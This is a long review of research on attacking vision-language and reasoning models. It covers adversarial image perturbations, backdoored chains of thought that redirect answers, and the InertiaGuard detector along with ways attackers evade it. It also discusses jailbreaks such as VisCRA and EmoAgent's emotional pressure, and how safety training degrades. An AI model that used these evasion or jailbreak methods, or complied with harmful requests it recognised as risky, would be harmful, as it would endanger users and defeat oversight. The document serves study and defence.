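Models can sometimes detect the tampering but fail to use that information. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 noticed odd visual artefacts in some pictures and still answered about the false scene. In a similar test by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT denied that an original portrait and its altered version showed the same person. When asked which picture had been altered, the models chose correctly and pointed to visible noise.

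Long answers can also reveal a substitution. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to resemble Roaccutane. When asked an open question about the drug's safety in pregnancy, Grok wrote a long explanation that named Roaccutane, which might alert a user holding a box of Tylenol. When the prompt required a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong safety verdict without naming Roaccutane. Checking online may not help either, since an altered photograph of Donald Trump also caused Google's reverse image search to return results about Musk.

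### Errors about relations and errors about objects

A perturbation can also make a model get the arrangement of objects wrong while it still recognises the objects themselves. These errors may be harder to notice, because the answer still mentions the right things. In an example from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 was given an altered photograph of food. It correctly answered that the photograph contained no cherries or peaches, but wrongly denied that a biscuit was to the left of a banana.

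One study tested six models on four benchmarks to see whether perturbations generally damage relational answers more than object recognition. Its attack pushes the encoder's vectors for a picture away from the original ones, rather than toward a target scene, with a perturbation limit of 4. The attack doesn't use the question, so every question about a picture is asked with the same altered version.

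For each kind of question, Banerjee and Saifuddin subtract accuracy on altered pictures from accuracy on the originals. They then compare the two drops:

ρ = ΔRel / ΔObj

G = ΔRel − ΔObj

The capability disparity ratio is the drop in relational accuracy divided by the drop in object accuracy, and the capability disparity gap is the difference between the two drops. In a hypothetical case, object accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and relational accuracy from 70% to 50%. The drops are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the ratio is 2 and the gap is 10 points.

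The ratio can mislead when both drops are small. If object accuracy fell by 0.1 points and relational accuracy by 0.2, the ratio would again be 2, but the gap would be only 0.1 points.

The clearest results come from GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs that labels object and relation questions separately. The accuracies below are in percent and the gaps in percentage points. SLADE, TeCoA and FARE are versions of LLaVA-1.5 whose encoders were trained further to resist perturbations.

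| Model | Object, original | Object, altered | Relation, original | Relation, altered | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 57.3 | 35.9 | 1.36 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 68.1 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 37.7 | 1.91 | 7.4 |
| SLADE | 85.6 | 76.6 | 57.4 | 48.2 | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| TeCoA | 74.6 | 73.4 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 1.30 | 0.3 |
| FARE | 78.8 | 76.9 | 50.2 | 47.8 | 1.29 | 0.5 |

Relational accuracy fell further in every row, though in the last three the difference is tiny.

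Banerjee and Saifuddin also added random Gaussian noise within the same limit. LLaVA's accuracy changed by no more than 0.05 points on either kind of question, so the damage in the main test came from the optimisation. But because the noise did so little harm, this test can't show whether relations are especially vulnerable to optimised perturbations or to any loss of visual information. A better comparison would use blur or stronger noise that lowered object accuracy by the same 16 points.

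Another possible explanation for the larger drop on relational questions is that they come with more crowded pictures. To test this, LLaVA was given all 2,378 questions about 637 pictures selected to have equal numbers of object and relation questions. Object accuracy fell by 13.7 points and relational accuracy by 19.3. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 1.25 to 9.68 points, so differences between the pictures are unlikely to explain it.

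Even with paired pictures, the questions differ in how easy they are to guess. GQA's object questions mainly ask whether something is present, so a model that ignored the picture could get about half of them right. Many of its relation questions ask for a name, which is harder to guess. Object accuracy may therefore have had less room to fall.

The evidence that relational accuracy drops is solid, but whether it drops more than object accuracy depends on how one adjusts for guessing. If guessing gets 50% of object questions and no relation questions right, LLaVA lost 44% of its object accuracy and 37% of its relational accuracy above the guessing level. If guessing gets 25% of relation questions right, the relational loss becomes 66%.

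### Where the pattern fails

The pattern is much weaker outside GQA. At the limit of 4, the gap is positive in all five GQA tests but in only 8 of the 17 other combinations of model and benchmark. Banerjee and Saifuddin also tried an attack that limits the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel value. In 8 of the 22 combinations, counting GQA, neither attack produced a larger relational loss.

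On Spatial-MM, a test of spatial reasoning, LLaVA lost 5.4 points on questions about one object and 1.5 on questions about two. Gemma 4 showed the expected pattern of a larger loss on two-object questions, losing 14.8 points on those and 13.2 on one-object questions. These categories only approximate object recognition and relational reasoning, since a question about one object can also concern its position.

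The medical results are mixed too. MedGemma, a version of Gemma that Google trained for medical use, answered questions about chest X-rays in the ReXVQA benchmark. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 76.7% on questions about whether something was present, and from 78.7% to 64.6% on questions about location and geometry. The second drop was 1.29 times the first, or about 3 points larger. In one case the model still recognised a catheter but placed a cloudy area at the base of the right lung instead of the left, an error that could lead a doctor who trusted the answer to look for disease on the wrong side.

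The general-purpose Gemma 4 did far worse on the same benchmark, falling from 77.6% to 17.5% on object questions and from 70.0% to 17.8% on relational ones. Its gap is −7.9 points because object accuracy started higher and both accuracies fell to almost the same level. The gap therefore doesn't show that its relational reasoning was more robust.

MedXpertQA, the other medical benchmark, is a weak test of vision because its questions contain so much written clinical detail that the models did about as well without the pictures. MedGemma lost 1.3 points on questions about medical understanding and 1.5 on those requiring more complex reasoning, but neither category specifically tests relations between objects.

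### What remains after adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers train a model on perturbed pictures so that it handles them correctly. TeCoA trains the encoder to match perturbed pictures with the right text. FARE trains it to give a perturbed picture a vector close to the one the original encoder gave the unaltered picture. SLADE applies related training to whole pictures and individual patches.

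Banerjee and Saifuddin conclude that these defences fail to close the gap between objects and relations. For this comparison they use a different measure, which takes ordinary LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered pictures as the baseline:

N = 100 × (A_LLaVA, original − A_defended, altered) / A_LLaVA, original

The residual gap is the percentage shortfall from the baseline on relational questions minus the shortfall on object questions. SLADE falls 10.7% short on objects and 16.0% short on relations, so its residual gap is 5.3 points. The gap is 6.3 points for FARE and 7.2 for TeCoA.

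Much of this comes from the choice of baseline. TeCoA's training had already lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures, and 5.9 of its 7.2 points were present before any attack, as were 4.3 of FARE's 6.3. SLADE kept its accuracy on ordinary pictures, and under attack it lost nearly as many points on objects (9.1) as on relations (9.2). It still shows a residual gap because LLaVA's relational accuracy is lower to begin with, so 9.2 points is a larger share of it. Measured in points from each model's own accuracy before the attack, all three defences nearly eliminated the gap on GQA.

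That may be too favourable to the defences, because the attack was probably not very strong. The limit on total change allows every picture that the limit of 4 allows, so the best attack under it should do at least as much damage. Yet LLaVA answered 53.9% of GQA questions correctly under the limit on total change and only 42.8% under the limit of 4, so the search must have missed some considerably more harmful perturbations.

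Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked FARE more thoroughly by using gradients through the language model as well as the encoder. Average accuracy across four question-answering benchmarks fell from 48.5% to 30.9% at a limit of 4. Banerjee and Saifuddin had found a loss of only 2.3 points on GQA at the same limit. The benchmarks differ, but the difference in losses is large enough to suggest that a stronger attack could reopen the gap between objects and relations.

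Malik and colleagues got better results with an encoder trained on a very large scale with perturbed pictures paired with text. Under their strongest attack at a limit of 8, LLaVA answered 25.9% of questions correctly with this encoder, compared with 14.2% with FARE and 0% with the ordinary encoder. Further adversarial training of the projector and language model raised this to 30.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 51.9% to 49.4%. When a model with an ordinary encoder received the same training, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and it still answered no questions correctly under the strongest attack.

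They also found that adding random noise to each picture before processing it partly protects ordinary models, with less computation. The noise moved the vectors of altered pictures back towards those of the originals, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. The defence still worked when the attacker planned for random noise, but not against an attacker with full access who adapted to the whole system.

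## When the chain of reasoning itself is redirected

An altered image that the model mistakes for another scene misleads its reasoning from the start, whereas a backdoored chain of thought can begin correctly and go wrong later. Zhang, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about a stop sign. The model recognises the sign and starts reasoning towards the correct option, but a sentence partway through redirects it to an option an attacker chose in advance.

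When a chain of thought goes wrong at the start, it still agrees with the answer, and only the picture contradicts them. A redirection partway through should be easier to find, because the end of the chain contradicts its beginning. However, models regularly write something like "wait", reconsider and settle on a different answer during ordinary reasoning, and a planted redirection can imitate that.

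### What the defender has to work with

Zhang, Wei and colleagues consider a company that runs a model in which someone else has planted such a backdoor. The company doesn't know the trigger and has no examples of redirected chains. But it controls the running model, so it can read token probabilities, run the same reasoning again with a different image, and collect a few dozen chains from inputs it trusts.

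Two of the four backdoors in their tests are versions of *ReShift* (2026), an attack that plants a change of direction in the reasoning that resembles a moment of insight. It reportedly preserves "statistical stealthiness". The other two, BadToken and ReWire, override the correct answer more bluntly or explain it away.

### Belief inertia

Zhang, Wei and colleagues observe that an honest change of mind usually comes with some hesitation. They therefore compare how much the model's answer changes during a stretch of reasoning with how uncertain the model was about the words it wrote in that stretch.

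To read the model's current belief, they stop the chain at the end of a sentence, add a cue that asks for the final answer, and record the probability of each option. If pᵢ is the belief before the stretch and pⱼ the belief after it, the revision is the KL divergence

B = Σₒ pⱼ(o) ln[pⱼ(o) / pᵢ(o)]

where o runs over the options. B is zero if nothing changed and large if the model now favours an option it had considered unlikely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

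The uncertainty is the summed entropy of the tokens in the stretch:

H = Σₜ Hₜ, with Hₜ = −Σᵥ πₜ(v) ln πₜ(v)

Here πₜ(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at position t. An even choice between two tokens contributes 0.69 nats, and a choice between one token at 99% and another at 1% contributes 0.056. Belief inertia is the difference:

BI = H − B

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and after a stretch of reasoning these become 0.02 and 0.98. The revision is

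B = 0.02 ln(0.02/0.9) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.1) ≈ −0.08 + 2.24 = 2.16 nats

If the stretch consists of seven tokens to which the model assigned 99% probability each, H is about 0.4 and the inertia is 0.4 − 2.16 = −1.76. If the model was less certain and H is 6 nats, roughly nine fair coin flips, the inertia is 3.84, even though the change of mind is the same size.

Under two assumptions, belief inertia can't be negative. The first is self-consistency, which means that the model's belief now equals the average of the beliefs it would reach over all the ways it might continue:

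pᵢ(o) = Σₛ′ q(s′) pⱼ(o | s′)

where q(s′) is the probability of writing continuation s′. No term in the sum is negative, so keeping only the continuation s that the model really wrote gives pᵢ(o) ≥ q(s) pⱼ(o). Rearranging gives ln[pⱼ(o)/pᵢ(o)] ≤ −ln q(s) for every option, and averaging over the options gives B ≤ −ln q(s).

The second assumption is greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token. Entropy Hₜ is the average of −ln πₜ(v) over all tokens v, and the most probable token has the smallest value, which is therefore at most Hₜ. Summing over the chosen tokens gives −ln q(s) ≤ H, so B ≤ H.

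In the example, the stretch had only 0.4 nats of entropy, so the model was at least 67% likely (e^−0.4) to write exactly that text. Afterwards, it gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.98. A self-consistent model would therefore have given the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.67 × 0.98 ≈ 0.66 before the stretch. This model gave it 0.1, which is a violation because it did not reflect how likely the model was to change its answer. With 6 nats, the minimum would be only about 0.002, so 0.1 would not be a violation.

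Real models satisfy neither assumption exactly. The cue interrupts the chain at arbitrary points, and an interrupted answer may not match the average later one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also penalized repetition when generating text, so the chosen token was not always the one the model rated highest. Many deployed models pick tokens at random in proportion to their probability, so the surprisal of a single unlikely token can exceed the entropy at its position. An honest chain can therefore have negative inertia, and a hijacked one can have positive inertia.

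For this reason, the InertiaGuard detector sets its threshold from 50 trusted chains for each model and task, rather than at zero. The target false-positive rate is 5%.

Harmless passages can also have low inertia, such as a concluding sentence or arithmetic on numbers the model has already read from the picture. To exclude these, the detector replaces the picture with a black frame and checks which token probabilities change. It considers only stretches of the chain with at least one token that depends strongly on the picture, because the trigger is in the picture. A planted turn and the resulting change of answer may fall in neighbouring sentences, so the detector searches stretches of every length and scores the chain by the lowest inertia it finds.

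### How well the detector works

Zhang, Wei and colleagues planted the four backdoors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks are in domain, meaning they also supplied the training examples for the backdoors, and the other two are out of domain. The table compares InertiaGuard with two monitors, separate models that check the chain for signs of hijacking. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random hijacked chain as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. "Caught" is the percentage of hijacked chains detected when the threshold is set for 5% false alarms. All figures are averages over the four backdoors.

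| Detector | AUROC, in domain | Caught, in domain | AUROC, out of domain | Caught, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InertiaGuard | 0.993 | 97.2 | 0.979 | 89.5 |
| Monitor that sees chain and picture | 0.985 | 90.6 | 0.925 | 35.3 |
| Monitor that sees only the chain | 0.963 | 56.4 | 0.794 | 9.6 |

In domain, the monitor that was given the image did nearly as well as InertiaGuard. Out of domain, its AUROC was still respectable, but it missed almost two thirds of the hijacks. The out-of-domain benchmarks contain harder questions, some at university level, and the monitor may have had trouble telling planted errors from ordinary ones.

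*ReShift*, at least as Zhang, Wei and colleagues rebuilt it, is not statistically stealthy. The entropy of the first token, long before any turn in the reasoning, separated *ReShift* chains from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.99, which made half of the test easier than it looks. The same statistic was close to chance for BadToken and ReWire.

Of the two parts of belief inertia, belief revision (a large change of answer) contributes more to detection than entropy. Out of domain, the detector caught 75.2% of hijacks without the entropy term and 18.7% without the belief revision term. Comparing the revision with entropy does, however, remove many of the remaining errors.

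A 5% false alarm rate would be a burden. If one chain in a thousand is hijacked, the company gets about 50 false alarms for every real detection. It could use a stricter threshold, but would then miss more hijacks.

Attackers who know about the detector can adapt. Varying the wording of the planted turn to raise its entropy barely helped, and InertiaGuard still caught 96.3% of these hijacks on one benchmark. Changing the answer over many small steps worked better and reduced the share caught to 78.4%. Detection at a low false alarm rate was also weaker for open-ended questions, where the model settles less firmly on a single wrong answer.

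The method also worked on several other models, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, where it detected 90.7% of hijacks from one of the *ReShift* versions. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters.

### Does the answer follow the chain?

Redirecting a chain of thought does harm only if what the model does next depends on it. Robot control is a good place to test this because the outcome is a movement rather than more text. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces commands for a robot. Some of these models write out their reasoning first.

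Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied one of them, DeepThinkVLA, on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. All ten take place in the same scene, so the picture doesn't show which task the robot should do. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning chain or both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

| Instruction | Chain of thought | Success (%) |
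|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3 |
| Correct | Altered to name the wrong object | 76.5 |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong object | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

A corrupted chain lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points even though the instruction was right. A correct chain recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to a wrong instruction, with an improvement on all ten tasks. That left success 38.0 points below normal, whereas Trinh, Azam and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that it would be 5 to 15 points below. The wrong instruction probably still steered the robot towards the wrong object, although the conflict between the instruction and the chain may itself have lowered success somewhat.

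Corrupting the chain had much less effect on other LIBERO tasks, lowering scores by 3.2 to 6.2 points. These tasks depend less on language because the scene or a fixed type of goal determines more of what to do.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a rather different result with the same robot model in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. They trained a second model to predict from a partial chain whether the reasoning would be correct, and used it to steer the next words. Steering raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. When the chain included a plan to grasp or release something, the gripper made the matching movement only 9.0% of the time without steering and 14.0% with it.

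A separate test on 100 episodes replaced the robot's entire chain of reasoning. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its original chain, 87% with one that named the wrong object, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no chain at all. None of these differences is statistically reliable.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Karnik and colleagues drew theirs from all four groups of LIBERO tasks, while Trinh, Azam and colleagues had found a large effect in only one group. The changes to the text also differ. Many of the corrections concerned details such as the state of the gripper, which is also visible in the model's image input, whereas the name of the target object may appear only in the text.

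The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 responded much more clearly to corrected reasoning. In one scene, it was turning left on a yellow arrow but planned to drive on because the light for going straight was green. Given correct reasoning, it slowed down. On 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the chain of reasoning reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Someone who could corrupt that chain might therefore cause collisions, although Karnik and colleagues did not test this.

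### How errors grow on the way to an action

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested on three robot models whether a small error in the picture grows with every step of reasoning. OpenVLA-OFT acts without reasoning, DeepThinkVLA reasons in text, and RD-VLA passes its internal vectors through the same processing step 12 times before acting. The table shows task success in percent for unaltered pictures, pictures with strong random noise, and pictures with an optimised perturbation limited to 8.

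| Model | Unaltered | Random noise | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 89.0 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0 | 92.7 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA | 89.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

RD-VLA was by far the most fragile, and its repeated step looked the obvious cause. If each repetition multiplied an error by a factor L, K repetitions would multiply it by L^K. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam estimated that L would have to be 1.192 to explain the model's overall sensitivity. Going from 8 repetitions to 12 should then roughly double the error in the robot's movements, since 1.192⁴ ≈ 2.0.

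The measured ratio was 1.005. The error was already fully amplified after 8 repetitions, and even after 4. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam conclude that the weakness is structural, not cumulative, and locate it in the image encoder and the state the repeated step settles into. Using fewer reasoning steps therefore would not have protected this model.

For DeepThinkVLA, the more an altered picture changed the written chain, the more it tended to change the movement (r = 0.44, over 3,000 observations). The change in the chain accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the change in movement. The error could travel from the picture through the chain to the action, or the picture could disturb the chain and the action separately. Under random noise, switching the chain off made no detectable difference to success, so the text reasoning may not be the source of this model's robustness. Each type of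 reasoning is also represented by just one model, and the three models differ in size and construction.

The same experiments show why a wrong start is hard to catch by reading the chain. A check that compared DeepThinkVLA's written plan with its instruction detected crude object swaps in the text almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996). For optimised changes to the picture, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.69. The altered picture affects the plan and the action together, so they stay consistent. A careful attacker who edited the text could also evade the check by putting the correct object's name back into the corrupted chain, which lowered the AUROC to 0.493.

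### Models that reason without written steps

Some models use latent reasoning, which replaces the written chain with a handful of internal vectors. This saves time and memory but leaves nothing for a person to read. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three vision-language models that reason this way, LVR, Monet and SkiLa, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text-reasoning model on which all three are based.

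They perturbed pictures by at most 4 to favour a particular wrong answer. On MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 18.3%. The latent models' accuracy fell from 55–62% to 5.0–11.3%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was responsible by giving a model an ordinary picture with the reasoning it had produced for the altered one, and the reverse. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMStar.

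| Model | Ordinary picture, own reasoning | Ordinary picture, reasoning from altered one | Altered picture, own reasoning | Altered picture, reasoning from ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (text) | 56 | 24 | 18 | 52 |
| LVR | 62 | 58 | 11 | 13 |
| Monet | 59 | 59 | 8 | 8 |
| SkiLa | 55 | 50 | 5 | 7 |

For the text model, the chain largely determined the answer. A good chain almost undid the effect of the altered picture, and a bad one caused errors even on an ordinary picture. Some of this may be copying, since a finished chain often states the answer. For the latent models, swapping the latent vectors changed very little, and replacing them with zeros had only a modest effect. Their errors arise because the altered picture shifts the preferred answer before reasoning begins, and the latent steps don't correct it.

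The attack may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of model. Chen and colleagues optimised the perturbation against the model's preference just before it starts to reason, which suits a model whose preference hardly changes as it reasons. An attack aimed at the written chain of reasoning might do more damage to Qwen2.5-VL.

Latent steps can affect a model's answers. When CoLaR, a text-only model that solves arithmetic problems, was given the latent reasoning from an attacked question, its accuracy on the original question fell from 27.3% to 1.0%. The same swap changed the accuracy of RoT, another text-only arithmetic model, by less than one percentage point.

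### When redirected reasoning ends in a bypassed refusal

A model's reasoning can also lead it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *VisCRA*, Sima, Cong and colleagues (2025) noticed that models often refused if they described a picture's harmful content in detail early in their reasoning. Their attack delays that description by hiding the most revealing part of the picture and leading the model to work out the missing content in stages, so that the model is already working on the task when the harm becomes explicit.

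*The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* (Xun, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses emotional pressure instead. Its system, EmoAgent, rewrites a harmful request with a respectable-sounding reason, then adds a pleading or angry tone. The paper compares EmoAgent with VisCRA on the Hades benchmark. The table shows success rates in percent, as judged by a safety classifier.

| Model | Hades alone | VisCRA | EmoAgent, pleading | EmoAgent, angry |
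|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 56.6 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| o4-mini | 0.4 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 31.1 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.3 | 79.7 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 3.2 | 69.5 | 76.3 | 71.6 |

These attacks are refusal bypasses, not reasoning distortions, under the first-failure rule. VisCRA works well only if the model correctly infers the hidden content of the picture, so its refusal fails first.

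EmoAgent shows even more clearly that a model can recognise a danger and still give a harmful answer. Xun and colleagues examined cases where the reasoning chain of Keye-VL-8B, an open reasoning model, had identified the risk in the picture. The model still gave a harmful answer in 23.1% of these cases when the request was direct and in 95.9% when it had an angry tone. Emotion explains only part of that increase, because the angry requests also gave a respectable reason. Across all requests to this model, the reason alone produced a success rate of 56.9%, and adding emotion raised it to 88.5% or 94.4%, depending on the tone. These averages also combine requests of very different seriousness. The pleading version succeeded on over 99% of requests for health or financial advice, but on 79.2% of those involving physical harm.

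Neither study shows that the chain caused the compliance. Both attacks change the user's input, which can affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. A swap like the one by Chen and colleagues would help test this. If a model refused the original request when given its own reasoning for that request, but complied when given the chain produced under emotional pressure, the chain would be part of the cause.

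A model that reasons before answering can still resist these attacks. Their overall success rates against OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons this way, stayed below 14% on both Hades and MM-SafetyBench. Sima and colleagues point out that o4-mini includes safety monitors that themselves use reasoning.

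## How adding vision and reasoning skills can weaken safety

Even without an attack, a model can start answering requests it used to refuse. Training a language model to use images or reason better usually changes the weights its refusals depend on. This may weaken the refusals even if the new skill works as planned, and tests of the new skill won't reveal the loss.

### What training on pictures does to refusals

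Visual instruction tuning data consists mostly of questions about pictures, paired with helpful answers. If few examples call for a refusal, training does little to preserve the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and updates that improve its picture descriptions can weaken that tendency.

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three early vision-language models with the language models they were built from. The researchers asked 40 questions on forbidden subjects, alone and combined with four text jailbreaks, and labelled all 1,800 responses by hand. Every vision-language model gave harmful answers more often than its original language model. For LLaVA-1.5, the difference was 6 percentage points on plain questions and 27.5 points with jailbreak text. The researchers attribute this to forgetting. But the vision-language models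 always received a picture, even if only a blank one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the picture.

Testing on text alone separates the effect of changing a model's weights from the effect of giving it pictures. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 Chat on LLaVA's picture data after removing every example that a text filter or an image filter flagged as unsafe. The attack success rate on requests without pictures rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, which must be due to the new weights. On requests with pictures, the rate was 96.2%.

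The model also became less cautious about harmless requests. Llama 2 Chat refused 68.0% of the questions in XSTest, which sound risky but are harmless, and the new model refused 19.6%. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 89.6% to 45.6%. Taking this share as H and the XSTest refusal rate as F, the threshold c used earlier for blank pictures moves from −0.86 to 0.48, a large shift towards answering. The difference z(H) − z(F), which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, barely changes, from 0.79 to 0.75. So the model may have become more willing to answer everything without getting much worse at telling the two apart. This calculation is suggestive at best, because the harmful and harmless requests come from different benchmarks.

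Adding multimodal safety examples to the picture training cut the success rate of attacks with pictures to 3.1%, but attacks using typed requests still succeeded 44.8% of the time. Training on the safety examples afterwards, as a separate stage, reduced both rates to 0.7%. However, that model refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, and its score on one of three general picture benchmarks fell from 61.2 to 2.0.

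### When the refusals are intact but the picture disables them

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, proposed a different cause. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 harmful typed requests, each with a harmless picture that was not needed to answer it. The model gave unsafe responses to 61.53% of them, compared with 1.91% without any picture. With a blank picture the rate was 56.87%, so the picture's content hardly mattered.

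The paper describes the last figure as the safety of the language model inside LLaVA, but it comes from LLaVA itself, with the same weights and no picture. The experiment therefore measures how a picture affects a model that has already been trained. It doesn't show how much safety the original language model lost during that training. LLaVA evidently refused harmful requests reliably when they were typed as plain text.

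The explanation of Liu and colleagues is that developers train the vision encoder and the language model separately, so a picture moves the activations away from the region in which the language model learned to refuse. They write this as

h(x, img) = h\*(x, img) + α[h(x, img′) − h(x)]

Here x is the typed request, img is the picture, and img′ is a meaningless picture. h\* is the ideal activation, which contains the information in the picture without the unwanted shift, and α is the strength of that shift. The correction runs the model on the request with and without the meaningless picture, uses the difference to estimate the shift, and removes it. The version that does this separately for each request reduced the unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, but also lowered a general usefulness score from 79.2 to 77.3.

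These studies point to two separate problems. The first is that training a model on pictures can weaken its refusals, even for typed requests. The second is that including a picture in a request can disable refusals that still work for typed requests. The earlier system that connected an encoder to GLM-5.2 could have only the second problem, because its language weights never changed.

Both accounts are from 2024 and concern models with little or no safety training on pictures. Even then, after training on a set of multimodal safety examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced unsafe responses to only 0.23% to 2.03% of the same requests. The shift also doesn't always go in the same direction, as the earlier tests with blank pictures showed.

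### Why rewarding correct answers can move refusals

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a geometry problem and two are correct. Correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO, a common method, makes the correct solutions more probable because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less probable because they scored 0.25 below it. A refusal would also score 0. The reward doesn't measure how the model would respond to a request for a weapon.

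Ghosal and colleagues attribute the loss of safety in multimodal reasoning models to this objective. Because the reward doesn't measure safety, nothing stops refusals from drifting, but this doesn't explain why they drift towards compliance. One plausible reason is that giving up on a maths problem is never rewarded, so training favours persistence, which then extends to requests the model should refuse.

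Developers also teach reasoning by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies how fine-tuning on 10,000 such solutions, none with harmful content, weakens the safeguards of Qwen2.5 models. A keyword search flagged 146 of the solutions, nearly all for the word "ricin" in scientific contexts. Drift can therefore occur without the harmful datasets that other researchers use for fine-tuning.

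Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning weakens safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes from experiments and a theoretical argument that training with checkable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found large safety losses in text-only models given several kinds of reasoning training, including two models whose only reasoning training was reinforcement learning.

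The published training stages of OLMo 3, a family of text-only open models, help show where in training safety changes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from OLMo 3's ordinary (Instruct) and reasoning (Think) branches. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

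| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Before either branch | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 7.6 |

The gap between the branches already existed after supervised fine-tuning and was smaller at the end. Between the last two rows, a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it. Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap to reasoning alone, because the branches differ in their data as well as in how much reasoning their training includes.

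They also tested versions in which reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 10.3% when the reward was for following instructions to 55.7% when it was for general tasks. The version trained on maths gave unsafe answers 35.1% of the time, slightly less often than the base model, though on a second benchmark its rate was slightly higher than the base model's. The type of task rewarded seems to matter more than whether a developer uses reinforcement learning at all.

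*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) offers another explanation, that the problem lies in the structure of the chain of thought. Kim and colleagues report strong safety after retraining models on 1,000 examples with a different structure.

### Multimodal reasoning models and their base models

Ghosal and colleagues compared R1-Onevision with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, on Hades, but only under attack. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested the two models on plain typed requests. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table gives simple averages over the ten topics the paper took from MM-SafetyBench. The attack uses pictures that contain harmful text.

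| Model | Base model | Plain requests | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | Qwen2.5-VL | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | – | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.0 | 3.4 |

R1-Onevision's refusals had weakened in general. Its responses to plain requests were about as harmful as its base model's responses under attack. The increase in the last column is smaller partly because the scores had little room left to rise.

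Fang and colleagues call this loss a reasoning tax. They tested five reasoning models and their four base models, and attack success rates averaged 59.52% for the reasoning models and 28.22% for the base models, a difference of 31.3 points. (The abstract gives 37.44% instead.) Some of the difference arises because the reasoning models can also fail by writing something harmful in their chain of thought. Counting only final answers, the difference is 25.9 points.

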